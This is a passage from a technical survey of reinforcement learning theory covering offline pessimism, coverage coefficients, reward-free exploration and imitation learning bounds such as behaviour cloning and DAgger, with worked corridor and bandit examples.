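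All-policy coverage can be impractical even for a designer who chooses what goes into the log. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where every sequence of actions leads to different states. With two actions and 20 steps, some policy has a coefficient of at least 2²⁰, about a million, whatever the data distribution. Environments with more structure are easier to cover. If d features determine the transition probabilities linearly, some distribution keeps every policy's coefficient below d times the number of actions.

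These coefficients measure how well the data cover individual state-action pairs, which is much less demanding than covering whole episodes. Importance sampling, an older way to evaluate a policy from another policy's data, multiplies the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities over an episode. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, the data come from choosing actions by coin flip, and the policy of interest always takes the first action. The product can reach 2²⁰ after 20 steps, while C_π is 2.

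### A three-armed bandit

A bandit is a problem with a single state, in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. An example is a choice among three rooms that each give a reward of 1 or 0 per visit, with a log of 1,000 visits.

| Room | True mean | Visits | Observed mean | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 900 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | 98 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
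| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

A greedy agent picks room C, which has the highest observed mean, and loses 0.6 per visit. The chance that both visits to room C are lucky is only 4 per cent, but with fifty such rooms, each visited twice, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 87 per cent.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse the *lower-confidence-bound* rule, which subtracts a penalty from each observed mean before comparing them:

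b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here A is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of visits to arm a, and δ is the accepted probability of error, 0.05 in the table. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean R(a) lies within b(a) of its observed mean. Let L(a) be the lower bound, a* the best arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. Then

R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ R(a*) − 2b(a*)

The regret is at most 2b(a*), or 0.10 in the table, and this bound does not depend on the penalties of the other arms. For the greedy rule, the corresponding bound is b(a*) + b(â). Since â could be any arm, the greedy bound is small only if the log covers all of them.

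In the worst case, the greedy rule's regret stays high even with more data. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every log size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90 per cent of the data and the greedy rule still has an average regret close to 0.3. The bandit can differ for each log size, so one arm can always have only a few visits.

The argument for the lower-confidence-bound rule also works with any other arm in place of a*. If the log contained only two visits to room A but many to room B, the rule would still be guaranteed to do nearly as well as choosing room B.

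### Estimate, subtract and plan

With more than one step, an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to episodes of H steps with *pessimistic value iteration*. The algorithm starts at the last step, where the value of whatever comes afterwards is 0, and works backwards:

1. Estimate the value of each state-action pair from the log, as the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state.
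2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s,a) large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the estimation error at every pair.
3. Cut the result off at 0 from below and at the largest possible remaining return from above.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value. Use that value as the state's value, and move one step back.

Let ι(s,a) be the amount by which the penalised value falls short of the value that step 1 would give with exact knowledge of the environment. Jin and colleagues split the regret of the resulting policy π̂ into three sums over the steps of an episode:

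regret = −Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π*[ι] + Σ E_π*[Q̂(s,π*) − Q̂(s,π̂)]

Q̂(s,π) is the penalised value of the action that π takes in s. The last sum cannot be positive, because π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂. The first sum is the dangerous one for a greedy planner, which selects π̂ using the same errors that the sum measures, and so tends to visit pairs whose values it overestimates. The penalty ensures that ι is never negative, so this sum cannot add to the regret. In the regret decomposition for frozen proxies, the corresponding part was the one that nobody could compute in advance. Because ι is also at most 2Γ, what remains is

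regret ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[Γ(s,a)]

So the regret bound depends only on uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, even though the algorithm is not given that path. The same bound holds for the shortfall relative to any other comparison policy.

Suppose an episode in the corridor lasts five steps without discounting, the log contains 10,000 walks to the right, and the penalty is, for illustration, 1/√N(s,a). Each of the five moves then has a penalty of 0.01, so the regret is at most 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on how many records come from the left half of the corridor. The learned policy can also do much better than the policy that produced the log. If nine tenths of the episodes had been aimless wandering, the bound would still depend only on the walks to the right.

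### Rates and lower bounds

A lower bound gives the regret that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. The table shows the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues for S states, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Pessimistic method | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One decision, at least two states | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | the same |
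| Many steps, discounted | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

Halving the regret generally takes four times as much data. In the first row, a log that has the best arm in 1% of its entries must be fifty times as large as one that has it in half. With many steps, the two columns differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ) once C* is well above 1. At γ = 0.9 this factor is 10, and the data needed grows with its square, so the method may need a hundred times as much data as the lower bound requires. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe that a more refined penalty would remove the factor of 1/(1−γ).

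Jin and colleagues prove bounds for linear decision processes, in which known features determine rewards and transition probabilities. If K episodes of H steps cover the optimal policy well, the regret is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K for d features, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that every algorithm has some environment and dataset for which its expected regret is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the optimal path. No algorithm can therefore always avoid regret from that uncertainty, and pessimism removes only the regret that comes from uncertainty along other paths.

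Pessimism is not always the best rule. If 90 per cent of the records in a bandit's log come from the best arm, choosing the most frequent arm fails with probability at most e^(−0.51N), which is below one in ten thousand after 20 records. The guaranteed bound on the loss of the lower-confidence-bound rule shrinks only like 1/√N. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of this rule's penalty is optimal both when C* is below 2 and when it is above. With several states, choosing the most frequent action loses its advantage, because the best action may be common overall but rare in some states. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct problems where choosing the most frequent action in each state loses at least C* − 1, no matter how long the log is.

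### Coverage and realizability in large state spaces

When there are too many states for a table, the penalty has to use shared features. For a linear decision process with feature vectors φ, Jin and colleagues use

Γ(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), with Λ = Σ φφᵀ + I

where the sum runs over the records in the log, I is the identity matrix and β sets the overall size of the penalty. The penalty is small if many records have feature vectors in a similar direction, even if the pair (s,a) itself never occurs. Coverage then concerns directions in feature space, and it can be finite when C_π is infinite.

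With more general function classes, coverage is not enough. Adding *realizability*, which means that the set F of candidate value functions contains the true one, may not be enough either, because a value function's training targets in reinforcement learning depend on its own estimates. In supervised learning, enough representative data and a set that contains the right answer usually suffice.

Jiang and Xie recall a result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy from 1996, which shows that a standard method, fitted Q-evaluation, can diverge even with infinite data and a realizable class with one parameter. A two-state example shows how. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and all rewards are 0. The model assigns the values w and 2w to the two states, so w = 0 is exactly right. The log contains both states equally often. Each round fits the model to γ times the current value of the next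 state, which is 2γw for both states. The best least-squares fit is

w_new = (2γw + 2 × 2γw) / 5 = 1.2γw

At γ = 0.9, each round multiplies w by 1.08, so if w starts at 1, it exceeds 2,000 after 100 rounds. This happens even though the class contains the true value and the log covers both states. The estimates diverge because the targets, (1.8w, 1.8w), do not have the form (v, 2v), so the model cannot represent them.

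The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which requires F to contain the target computed from each function in F. This condition is much stronger than realizability. Adding functions to F can break it, because F must then contain their targets too.

Checking directly whether a candidate function is consistent with its own targets could avoid this assumption, but the log doesn't permit it. Each record contains only one random next state, so the squared error mixes the candidate's inconsistency with the randomness of that next state. Separating them would take two independent next states from the same pair, which only a simulator can supply on demand. Jiang and Xie report that Foster and colleagues showed in 2021 that realizability and a bounded C_π are not enough in general. In some problems that satisfy both conditions, no algorithm can estimate a policy's return accurately from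 a manageable amount of data.

Stronger assumptions restore the guarantee. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm that keeps every value function consistent with the log and judges each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. If F is realizable for all policies and Bellman complete for the comparison policy, the regret relative to that policy is of order

V_max/(1−γ) × √( C_π log(|F||Π|/δ) / N )

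where V_max is the largest possible return and Π is the set of policies. The sizes of F and Π enter only through a logarithm. Versions for neural networks, however, replace parts of these algorithms with heuristics that void the guarantees. For example, practitioners compute the penalty from the features in a network's last layer, as if those features were fixed and the problem linear in them.

### Pessimism about the goal

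So far the log has contained the intended reward for each pair, and pessimism has guarded against sampling error. In the corridor's training level there is no sampling error about the reward, but the data still leave the goal open. Jiang and Xie state the worst-case construction for uncertain dynamics. Applied to uncertain rewards, it collects the set 𝓡 of reward functions that fit the data and solves

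maximise over π the minimum over R in 𝓡 of J(π,R)

We give every move the two features from the linear reward model, so reaching the cheese is worth w₁ and reaching the dish is worth w₂. The weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 to fit the training data, and we assume that neither is negative.

In the level with the door, this rule correctly makes the agent walk right. Walking right reaches the cheese and the dish together and earns 0.656 under every reward in the set. Going through the door to the lone dish earns 0.729w₂, which is 0 in the worst case. An agent that maximised the proxy would open the door. Here the data cover a good policy, and pessimism stops the agent from abandoning it for an uncertain gain.

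When the cheese moves to −5 and the dish stays at +5, no covered policy remains. An agent that walks left with probability p and right otherwise earns

0.656 × [p w₁ + (1−p) w₂]

In the worst case, always walking left earns 0 because only the dish counts, and always walking right earns 0 because only the cheese counts. The worst-case return is highest at p = ½, where the agent chooses a direction by coin toss and earns 0.328 on average whatever the weights, half of what an agent that knew the goal would earn. From cell 2, where the dish is closer, it would go to the cheese with probability 0.60 to balance the two returns. If the episode continued after the first object, the agent would fetch both, in random order. More training episodes would not change this behaviour, because they would only give more evidence that w₁ + w₂ = 1.

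The coin toss stays at 0.328 even if negative weights such as (5,−4) are allowed, because the agent reaches cheese and dish equally often, so its average feature vector points in the direction (1,1), the only direction in the data. Jiang and Xie describe a measure of coverage that requires data only in the direction of a policy's average features. By that measure, the data cover the coin toss even though every state the policy visits is new.

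Penalizing each pair separately cannot produce this solution. After 10,000 training examples, the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is 0.01 for the cheese and dish together, but 0.71 for either one alone. If the dish feature is three times as large as the cheese feature, the fitted reward is 0.1 for a lone cheese and 0.9 for a lone dish, and the uncertainty is 0.95 for both. A small β therefore leaves the dish ahead. A β above 0.95 pushes both values below zero, and the cut-off at 0 then makes either object worth no more than pacing about.

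Jiang and Xie point out that maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret can lead to different policies. Suppose a person reveals that a lone cheese is at least as good as a lone dish, so that w₁ ≥ ½. If the agent maximises worst-case return, every p from ½ to 1 still guarantees 0.328, because the two objects may be equally valuable. If it minimises worst-case regret, it goes straight to the cheese, because the cheese is best or tied for best under every remaining reward.

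Another objective is to maximize the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, which ensures that the resulting policy is never worse than the reference under any reward in the set. If the reference is the right-walking policy from training, any step towards the cheese could do worse than the reference under some reward in the set, so the agent keeps walking to the dish.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

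When the data are comparisons, the set of plausible rewards comes from a model of people's choices, usually the exponential one that Tien and colleagues used. The standard *maximum-likelihood* estimate picks the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

That estimate has the same weakness as the greedy rule. Suppose people preferred room A to room B in 90 of 100 comparisons, which implies a reward gap of log 9 = 2.2. Room C was compared only once, with A, and won. The likelihood keeps rising as C's reward increases, so the estimate sets C's reward as high as the model permits, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward goes to C. Yet if A's true reward were 2 higher than C's, C would still win a single comparison 12 per cent of the time.

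*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this problem for rewards that are linear in known features. The maximum-likelihood estimate converges as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on it can fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the estimate does better under suitable coverage assumptions. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the lower bound must also apply to a difference, such as a room's advantage over a reference room. With A as the reference, A's advantage is exactly 0 and B's is clearly negative. C's advantage has a very low lower bound because it rests on one comparison, so the pessimistic choice is A.

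The χ² divergence allows pessimism without estimating the uncertainty of each pair. The average reward error on a policy's visits is at most √(1 + χ²(μ_π‖μ_D)) times the root-mean-square error on the data, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the earlier χ² bound. Subtracting a suitable multiple of √(1 + χ²(μ_π‖μ_D)) from a policy's estimated return therefore gives a lower bound on its true return. Jiang and Xie note that 1 + χ²(μ_π‖μ_D) is never larger than C_π.

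As the door example showed, KL divergence responds only weakly to rarely visited states. Jiang and Xie therefore call its logarithm a very weak regulariser, and cite work on language models in which KL-type penalties alone did not keep policies within the data. The χ² objective of Laidlaw and colleagues has nearly the same form as this lower bound. The weight of its penalty depends on the correlation between proxy and intended reward, so unlike a penalty for sampling error, it does not vanish as the dataset grows.

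### When the set leaves out the intended reward

All these guarantees require the intended reward to be among the candidates. They fail for the earlier planner whose reward table is indexed only by the cell the agent enters. Ten thousand training episodes record a reward of 1 for entering cell +5, so with a penalty of 1/√N the lower bound is 0.99. After the cheese moves to −5, the pessimistic planner walks to the dish with a supposedly guaranteed return of 0.65 and receives 0. A table indexed by the full state would have had no data for the new level and would have penalised every move in it, but merging the states hides this lack of data from the penalty calculation. Even a penalty ten times as large would not help, because the lower bound for cell +5 would still be 0.9, and the log records no reward for entering any other cell.

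## What exploration without a reward can guarantee

An offline learner cannot fill the gaps in its logged data, but an agent that can still act in the training environment can fill some of them deliberately, even before anyone has chosen a reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who wants to check a deployed system against several safety criteria after someone has collected the data. Each criterion is in effect a reward function, so the same dataset has to work for all of them.

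Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) turned this into a formal problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. (Chi Jin, the first author, is not the Jin of pessimistic value iteration.) In the *exploration phase*, the agent runs episodes of H steps and records states and actions but no rewards. In the *planning phase*, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must compute a policy with regret at most ε. Returns are undiscounted sums over the H steps, but the reward may depend on the step, so a designer can still include a discount in it.

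### Learning to reach every state

Random actions explore badly. To reach the end of a 20-cell corridor in 20 steps, an agent that moves at random has to go right 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues makes each state a temporary goal instead:

1. For each state s and step h, set a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. Run a standard learning algorithm on this reward and keep all the policies it used.
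2. Alter those policies so that they choose a random action in s at step h.
3. Pool the policies for all states and steps. For each further episode, draw one policy from the pool and record what happens.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each action led to each next state.
5. When a reward function arrives, plan in the estimated model.

No algorithm can collect much data in a state that is almost impossible to reach. A state is *δ-significant* at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. A state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes on average is insignificant at δ = 10⁻⁵, and an unreachable state is insignificant at every positive δ.

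Let μ_π(s,a,h) be the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h, and let μ_E(s,a,h) be the same probability for the exploration data. If step 1 runs long enough, then with high probability

μ_π(s,a,h) / μ_E(s,a,h) ≤ 2SAH

for every policy, every action and every δ-significant state, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The proof multiplies three factors. The policies trained to reach s get there, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy, which gives a factor of 2. Choosing the action at random gives a factor of A. The policies for one state and step make up 1/(SH) of the pool, which gives the rest. Offline theory has to assume a finite concentrability coefficient, whereas here the agent produces one for all policies at once.

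Leaving out the insignificant states has little effect because, with δ = ε/(2SH²), their estimated transitions can change any policy's return by at most ε/2.

### The number of episodes

Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors and a term in 1/ε, and that every algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² in the worst case. When a single reward is known in advance, the requirement is about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the reward increases it by a factor of S. For example, an action may lead at random to one of many states. If the reward is known, the agent needs only the average value of those states, which is a single number, but preparing for any reward requires the whole distribution, which takes about S numbers. This can happen in about S different states, which is why S is squared.

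Ménard and colleagues lowered the horizon factor to H³ in 2021. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that this factor cannot be lowered further if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. In the paper's hard example, the agent can wait in its starting state, and each of about H possible departure times has its own unknown transition distribution.

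The factor of S disappears if the reward will come from a limited list, as it might when a designer can name the suspected proxies. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) achieves a rate of about H³SA/ε² episodes for a list of polynomial size, which is essentially the best possible even for one known reward. Its bound also has a term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, which Ridel and Cohen reduce to H⁴S²A/ε. The corridor's training level has 11 states (ten cells and one state for a finished episode), two actions and ten steps. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term is 2.2 million episodes, the older extra term is 2.3 trillion, and the new one is 24 million.

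These are worst-case figures. The corridor has no randomness, so an agent can learn its dynamics by trying each of 20 moves once.

Exploration still has to proceed in stages when many agents run in parallel. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), a central algorithm can revise the agents' policies only between learning phases. A polynomial number of agents is enough with H phases, but with only ρ < H phases, the number must grow exponentially in H/ρ.

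### Entropy and other substitutes for coverage

A simpler goal is to visit states as evenly as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) maximises the entropy of the distribution of visited states, which is highest when every state is visited equally often. Its algorithm generates a sequence of reward functions and passes each to an ordinary planner. The number of planning calls does not depend on the number of states.

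An agent can come close to maximal entropy and still never visit a state where the proxy is wrong. With 1,000 equally accessible rooms, an agent that never enters one of them loses only log(1000/999) = 0.001 in entropy, and that room may be the one where the proxy fails. Jin and colleagues calculate that maximising entropy would need a number of samples proportional to S⁵ to reach a ratio guarantee like theirs, although a better analysis might lower that figure. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) reduces the number of samples needed to maximise entropy to H²SA/ε², below the lower bound for reward-free exploration. This guarantee is weaker, however, because its ε measures a shortfall in entropy rather than regret.

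Ridel and Cohen's method approximately maximises the sum of log μ_E(s,a,h) over all state-action pairs and steps. This objective equals minus infinity if the agent never visits a reachable room. Their agent runs a single learning algorithm with a changing reward of 1/(c + n) for each pair, where n is the number of past visits and c is a constant. At the exact maximum, the ratios μ_π/μ_E for any policy add up to at most SAH, so no single ratio can exceed SAH. The algorithm achieves this up to logarithmic factors, except for pairs that are hard to reach.

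Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, connect such objectives through one parameter, ρ. Each pair has a weight for its importance, and its priority is the ratio of that weight to its visit frequency, raised to the power ρ. A pair whose visit frequency is a tenth of its weight gets ten times the priority of a pair whose frequency equals its weight at ρ = 1, and a thousand times at ρ = 3. As ρ grows, the method approaches minimising the largest ratio. Gu and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known, so their convergence result does not account for having to learn them.

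An exploration bonus can also be a proxy that separates from its intended goal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can keep a random display switched on. Bonuses based on how surprising an observation is keep rewarding the agent for watching the display, even when it already knows the display's probabilities and learns nothing about the world.

### Linear environments

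An agent can't visit every state in a large environment, but it may not need to if states share features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies *linear MDPs*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. During exploration, the agent's reward is u/H, where u is the penalty that pessimistic value iteration uses in such environments, capped at H. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts u to avoid unfamiliar directions in feature space, so using it as a reward leads the agent to explore them. The reward falls as data accumulate in a direction, and after about d³H⁶/ε² episodes it is small on average along the path of every policy. The agent can then plan for any number of linear rewards, however many states there are.

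Wang and colleagues add u to the estimated values again when they plan, while Ridel and Cohen subtract a similar term in their tabular algorithm. Either choice works after good exploration because the uncertainty is small in the states a policy is likely to reach.

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) lowers the requirement to d²H⁵/ε². It also shows that not knowing the reward does not increase the requirement in linear MDPs, as it does by a factor of S in tabular MDPs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends reward-free exploration to kernel models, which are more flexible than linear ones.

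The assumption about transitions is essential. For the case where only the optimal action values are linear in the features, Wang and colleagues construct a branching tree in which one of 2^(H−2) final branches leads to a special state, and the features don't indicate which one. Any algorithm exploring this tree without the reward needs on the order of 2^H episodes, about a billion at H = 30. If the agent knew the reward while exploring, a polynomial number would be enough in a deterministic environment like this one.

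### When the explored states carry reward labels

The discussion so far assumes that the designer is given a complete and correct reward function. A designer who has to learn it can ask for a reward label on every explored state-action pair. Jin and colleagues remark that their exploration data are sufficient for this too, because they include every significant pair often enough.

This closes the gap through which a reward model with low training error could cause high regret. Let ε₁ be the average absolute difference between R̃ and R per recorded step, and suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Applying the ratio guarantee to the significant states, and the maximum error of 1 to the others, gives for every policy

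|J(π,R) − J(π,R̃)| ≤ 2SAH²ε₁ + HSδ

where J is now the total over H steps. The regret of a policy that is optimal for R̃ is at most twice the right side. If the planner works with estimated transitions, its planning error comes on top. The learned policy no longer needs a coverage term of its own, because the ratio holds for whatever policy the optimiser chooses.

In the three-room example, the base policy entered the dish room once in 1,000 choices, so a mean error of 0.001 put no useful limit on regret. If the agent explores each room a third of the time, the same mean error limits regret to 0.003.

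The same calculation applies to the corridor with the door and the lone dish behind it. It has 14 states, counting the agent's cell, whether the door is open, and one state for a finished episode. With three actions and five steps, 2SAH = 420. Some policy is certain to step onto the lone dish on its fourth move, so the exploration data contain that move in at least one episode in 420 on average. After 1,260 episodes, the chance that the data contain the move is at least 95 per cent.

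The proxy that gives a reward of 1 for either dish had no error on the base policy's data, but its mean error on the exploration data is at least 1/420 per episode, or 1/2,100 per step. A learner with a lower mean error on the exploration data cannot have learned this proxy.

When levels share features, the label from one level can be useful in others. In the linear reward model, the lone dish's label of 0 is enough to identify the weights (1,0), the intended reward. If the cheese later moves to −5, a planner that knows the new dynamics goes to the cheese, even though every state is new. This depends on the reward being linear in these two features.

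### When only transitions are recorded

Without labels, the same exploration makes the agent competent but leaves its goal as ambiguous as before. In the plain training level, the agent learns how every move works and can plan equally well to reach the cheese or the dish.

Better knowledge of the transitions can make a wrong reward more harmful. A pessimistic planner with only the base policy's log would avoid the door, because the log has no data on what lies behind it. Reward-free exploration adds data on how to open the door and reach the second dish. If the planner's reward is the frozen proxy, it then takes that route and loses its entire intended return. The exploration guarantee still holds, since the policy is optimal for the reward the planner was given.

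A designer can, however, use the transition data to find where labels would help. Jin and colleagues prove that the estimated model gives nearly the right return for every policy under every reward. A designer who suspects that the dish is a proxy can therefore plan in the model with the dish as the reward, evaluate the resulting policy under the cheese reward, and find the conflict behind the door without deploying the policy. In the plain training level, which is non-distinguishing, the same check finds no conflict.

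*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that always see transitions but only sometimes see rewards. For instance, a human supervisor may go home while the task stays the same. The algorithm counts visits and observed rewards separately because only observed rewards reduce uncertainty about the goal. If the agent can never observe some reward, many environments with identical dynamics but different rewards fit its experience, and it cannot tell them apart however much it explores.

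The usual rule of exploring whatever might be good fails here because the agent would keep returning forever to a move whose reward stays hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues instead use an agent that first makes a sufficient effort to observe each reward, then assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has never seen. They prove that this agent approaches the best worst-case policy after a polynomial number of samples. In the door example, it would not approach an unlabelled lone dish. In the shifted corridor, neither the lone cheese nor the lone dish has a label, so the agent would assign both the minimum reward and have no reason to approach either.

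Sometimes the agent has to give up reward to see a label. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the values of a large and a small coin become visible only after the agent presses a button. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable and takes the small one, which is nearer, so it never learns that the large one is worth more.

### Layouts that no policy can reach

All these guarantees apply only to the environment in which the agent explored. In the corridor's training level, every state with the cheese at −5 is insignificant at any positive δ, so the ratio guarantee doesn't cover it. Leaving out such states is harmless as long as every policy rarely or never visits them. After the shift, the agent starts in one of them, so the regret bound no longer holds.

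The designer can add the missing layouts to the starting distribution. With 11 possible cells for the cheese and 11 for the dish, there are 121 layouts, and the number of full states grows from about 11 to about 1,331. The S² in the general rate then multiplies the number of episodes by about 14,600. The corridor's deterministic moves avoid most of that increase, but a tabular method still needs separate data from each layout, or at least 121 times as much in total. Each additional object that can be in any cell multiplies the number of layouts by 11.

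In a 13 × 13 maze with one fixed wall layout, a mouse, a piece of cheese and a dish already have 169³ possible combinations of positions, or about 4.8 million. With four actions, S²A is about 9 × 10¹³, before accounting for the horizon and accuracy terms in the formula. Choosing levels adversarially can direct training to informative layouts first, but only if the level generator can produce them.

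## Compounding errors in imitation learning

Reward-free exploration spreads an agent's data over every state it can reach. Imitation learning usually starts from much narrower data, a log of an expert doing the task. The learner sees no rewards and tries to match the expert's performance by copying. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy π̂ that predicts the expert's action from the state.

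The expert's concentrability coefficient on this log is 1, the lowest possible, so the log looks ideal by the standards of offline learning. But the imitator's coefficient becomes infinite as soon as one of the imitator's mistakes leads to a state the expert never visited. This change in the states visited is a policy-induced shift.

### From an error rate of ε to a loss of εT²

Suppose a task lasts T steps (the horizon, called H in the last two sections) and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the expert in the expert's state at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the T steps. A validation test on held-out demonstrations measures ε.

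Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss relative to the expert can grow with the square of the horizon. The reasoning is short. Until their first disagreement, the imitator and the expert visit the same states, so the first disagreement falls on step t with probability at most ε_t. After it, the imitator may be anywhere, and each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left can cost up to 1 more than the expert's. Therefore

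extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = εT²

An agent must follow a path for 100 steps, with a penalty of 1 for each step off it. The expert never leaves the path, so the log of its actions has no examples of what to do off it. At each step on the path, the imitator has a 0.001 probability of leaving it, so it copies the expert with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The table gives the expected number of steps off the path.

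| | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns after one step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Never returns, slips equally likely at every step | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Never returns, all slips at the first step | 10 | 40 |

Validation accuracy is the same in all three rows. In the middle row, only 9.5 per cent of 100-step episodes contain a slip, but a slip spoils about half the episode on average. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. In the last row, the average error rate is the same but all the error occurs at the start, and the loss equals the bound of εT² exactly. The bound is therefore tight, though the first row shows that it describes a worst case.

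### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind would make slips rarer but would still show nothing of the grass. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data where the imitator actually goes. Their algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the record.
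2. Run the current policy and note the states it visits. (In early rounds the expert may take over some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.)
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best on validation.

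The guarantee comes from online learning, where an algorithm picks a policy in each round and only then learns that round's loss function. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. (This is a different quantity from regret under the intended reward.) In DAgger, the loss ℓ_i of round i measures disagreement with the expert on the states that policy π̂_i visits. Retraining on all the data means choosing the policy that would have done best in the rounds so far. If the loss is strongly convex, this rule is no-regret, so after N rounds

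(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy over all rounds, and γ_N shrinks roughly like 1/N. Each term on the left is a policy's loss on the states it visits itself. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so its loss on the states it will meet in use is at most ε_N + γ_N.

A low error rate on the imitator's own states gives a better bound if the expert can repair mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. This is the *recoverability* condition, and a small u means that mistakes are cheap to undo. Now let the imitator act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, and raise t from 0 to T one step at a time. Each increase replaces one expert action with one of the imitator's, which differs with some probability and then costs at most u. If the imitator's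 average error rate on its own states is ε, the T replacements add up to

extra cost ≤ uTε

If the expert would immediately return to the path, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If the path runs along a cliff, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again, so the guarantee improves on cloning only where recovery is possible. The error ε_N may also exceed the cloning error, because the aggregated data include states that the policy class may be unable to handle. With unlimited data in each round, about uT rounds reduce the loss to uTε_N plus a constant, ignoring logarithmic factors.

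Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, the cloned controller did not improve with more laps of data, since the laps were all alike. DAgger's controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of getting away from an obstacle at close range. DAgger's policy covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long. The gain over ordinary training was much smaller on handwriting recognition, where earlier predictions affect only a small part of the input. There, DAgger raised the share of characters recognised correctly from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

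### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

The bound εT² applies to a given ε. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how small ε becomes with n demonstrations. They studied cloning with the *log loss*, which is −log of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Minimising this loss over whole episodes amounts to fitting the distribution of the expert's episodes.

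Suppose the expert is deterministic, the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, and the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss relative to the expert ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear in the bound because the proof uses the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once during an episode. This probability is the same whether the expert or the imitator is acting, because an episode without disagreement is equally likely under both. Measuring disagreement on the expert's states instead of the imitator's therefore adds no error, and the loss is at most R times this probability.

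This agrees with the older bound. In the path example, the probability of any disagreement is at most εT and R equals T, so the bound is again εT². Foster and colleagues show that εT as a whole falls with more data at the rate the earlier analysis guaranteed only for ε. With T = R = 100, a logarithmic term equal to 10 and 10,000 demonstrations, their bound is 0.8, while the older one is of order 10.

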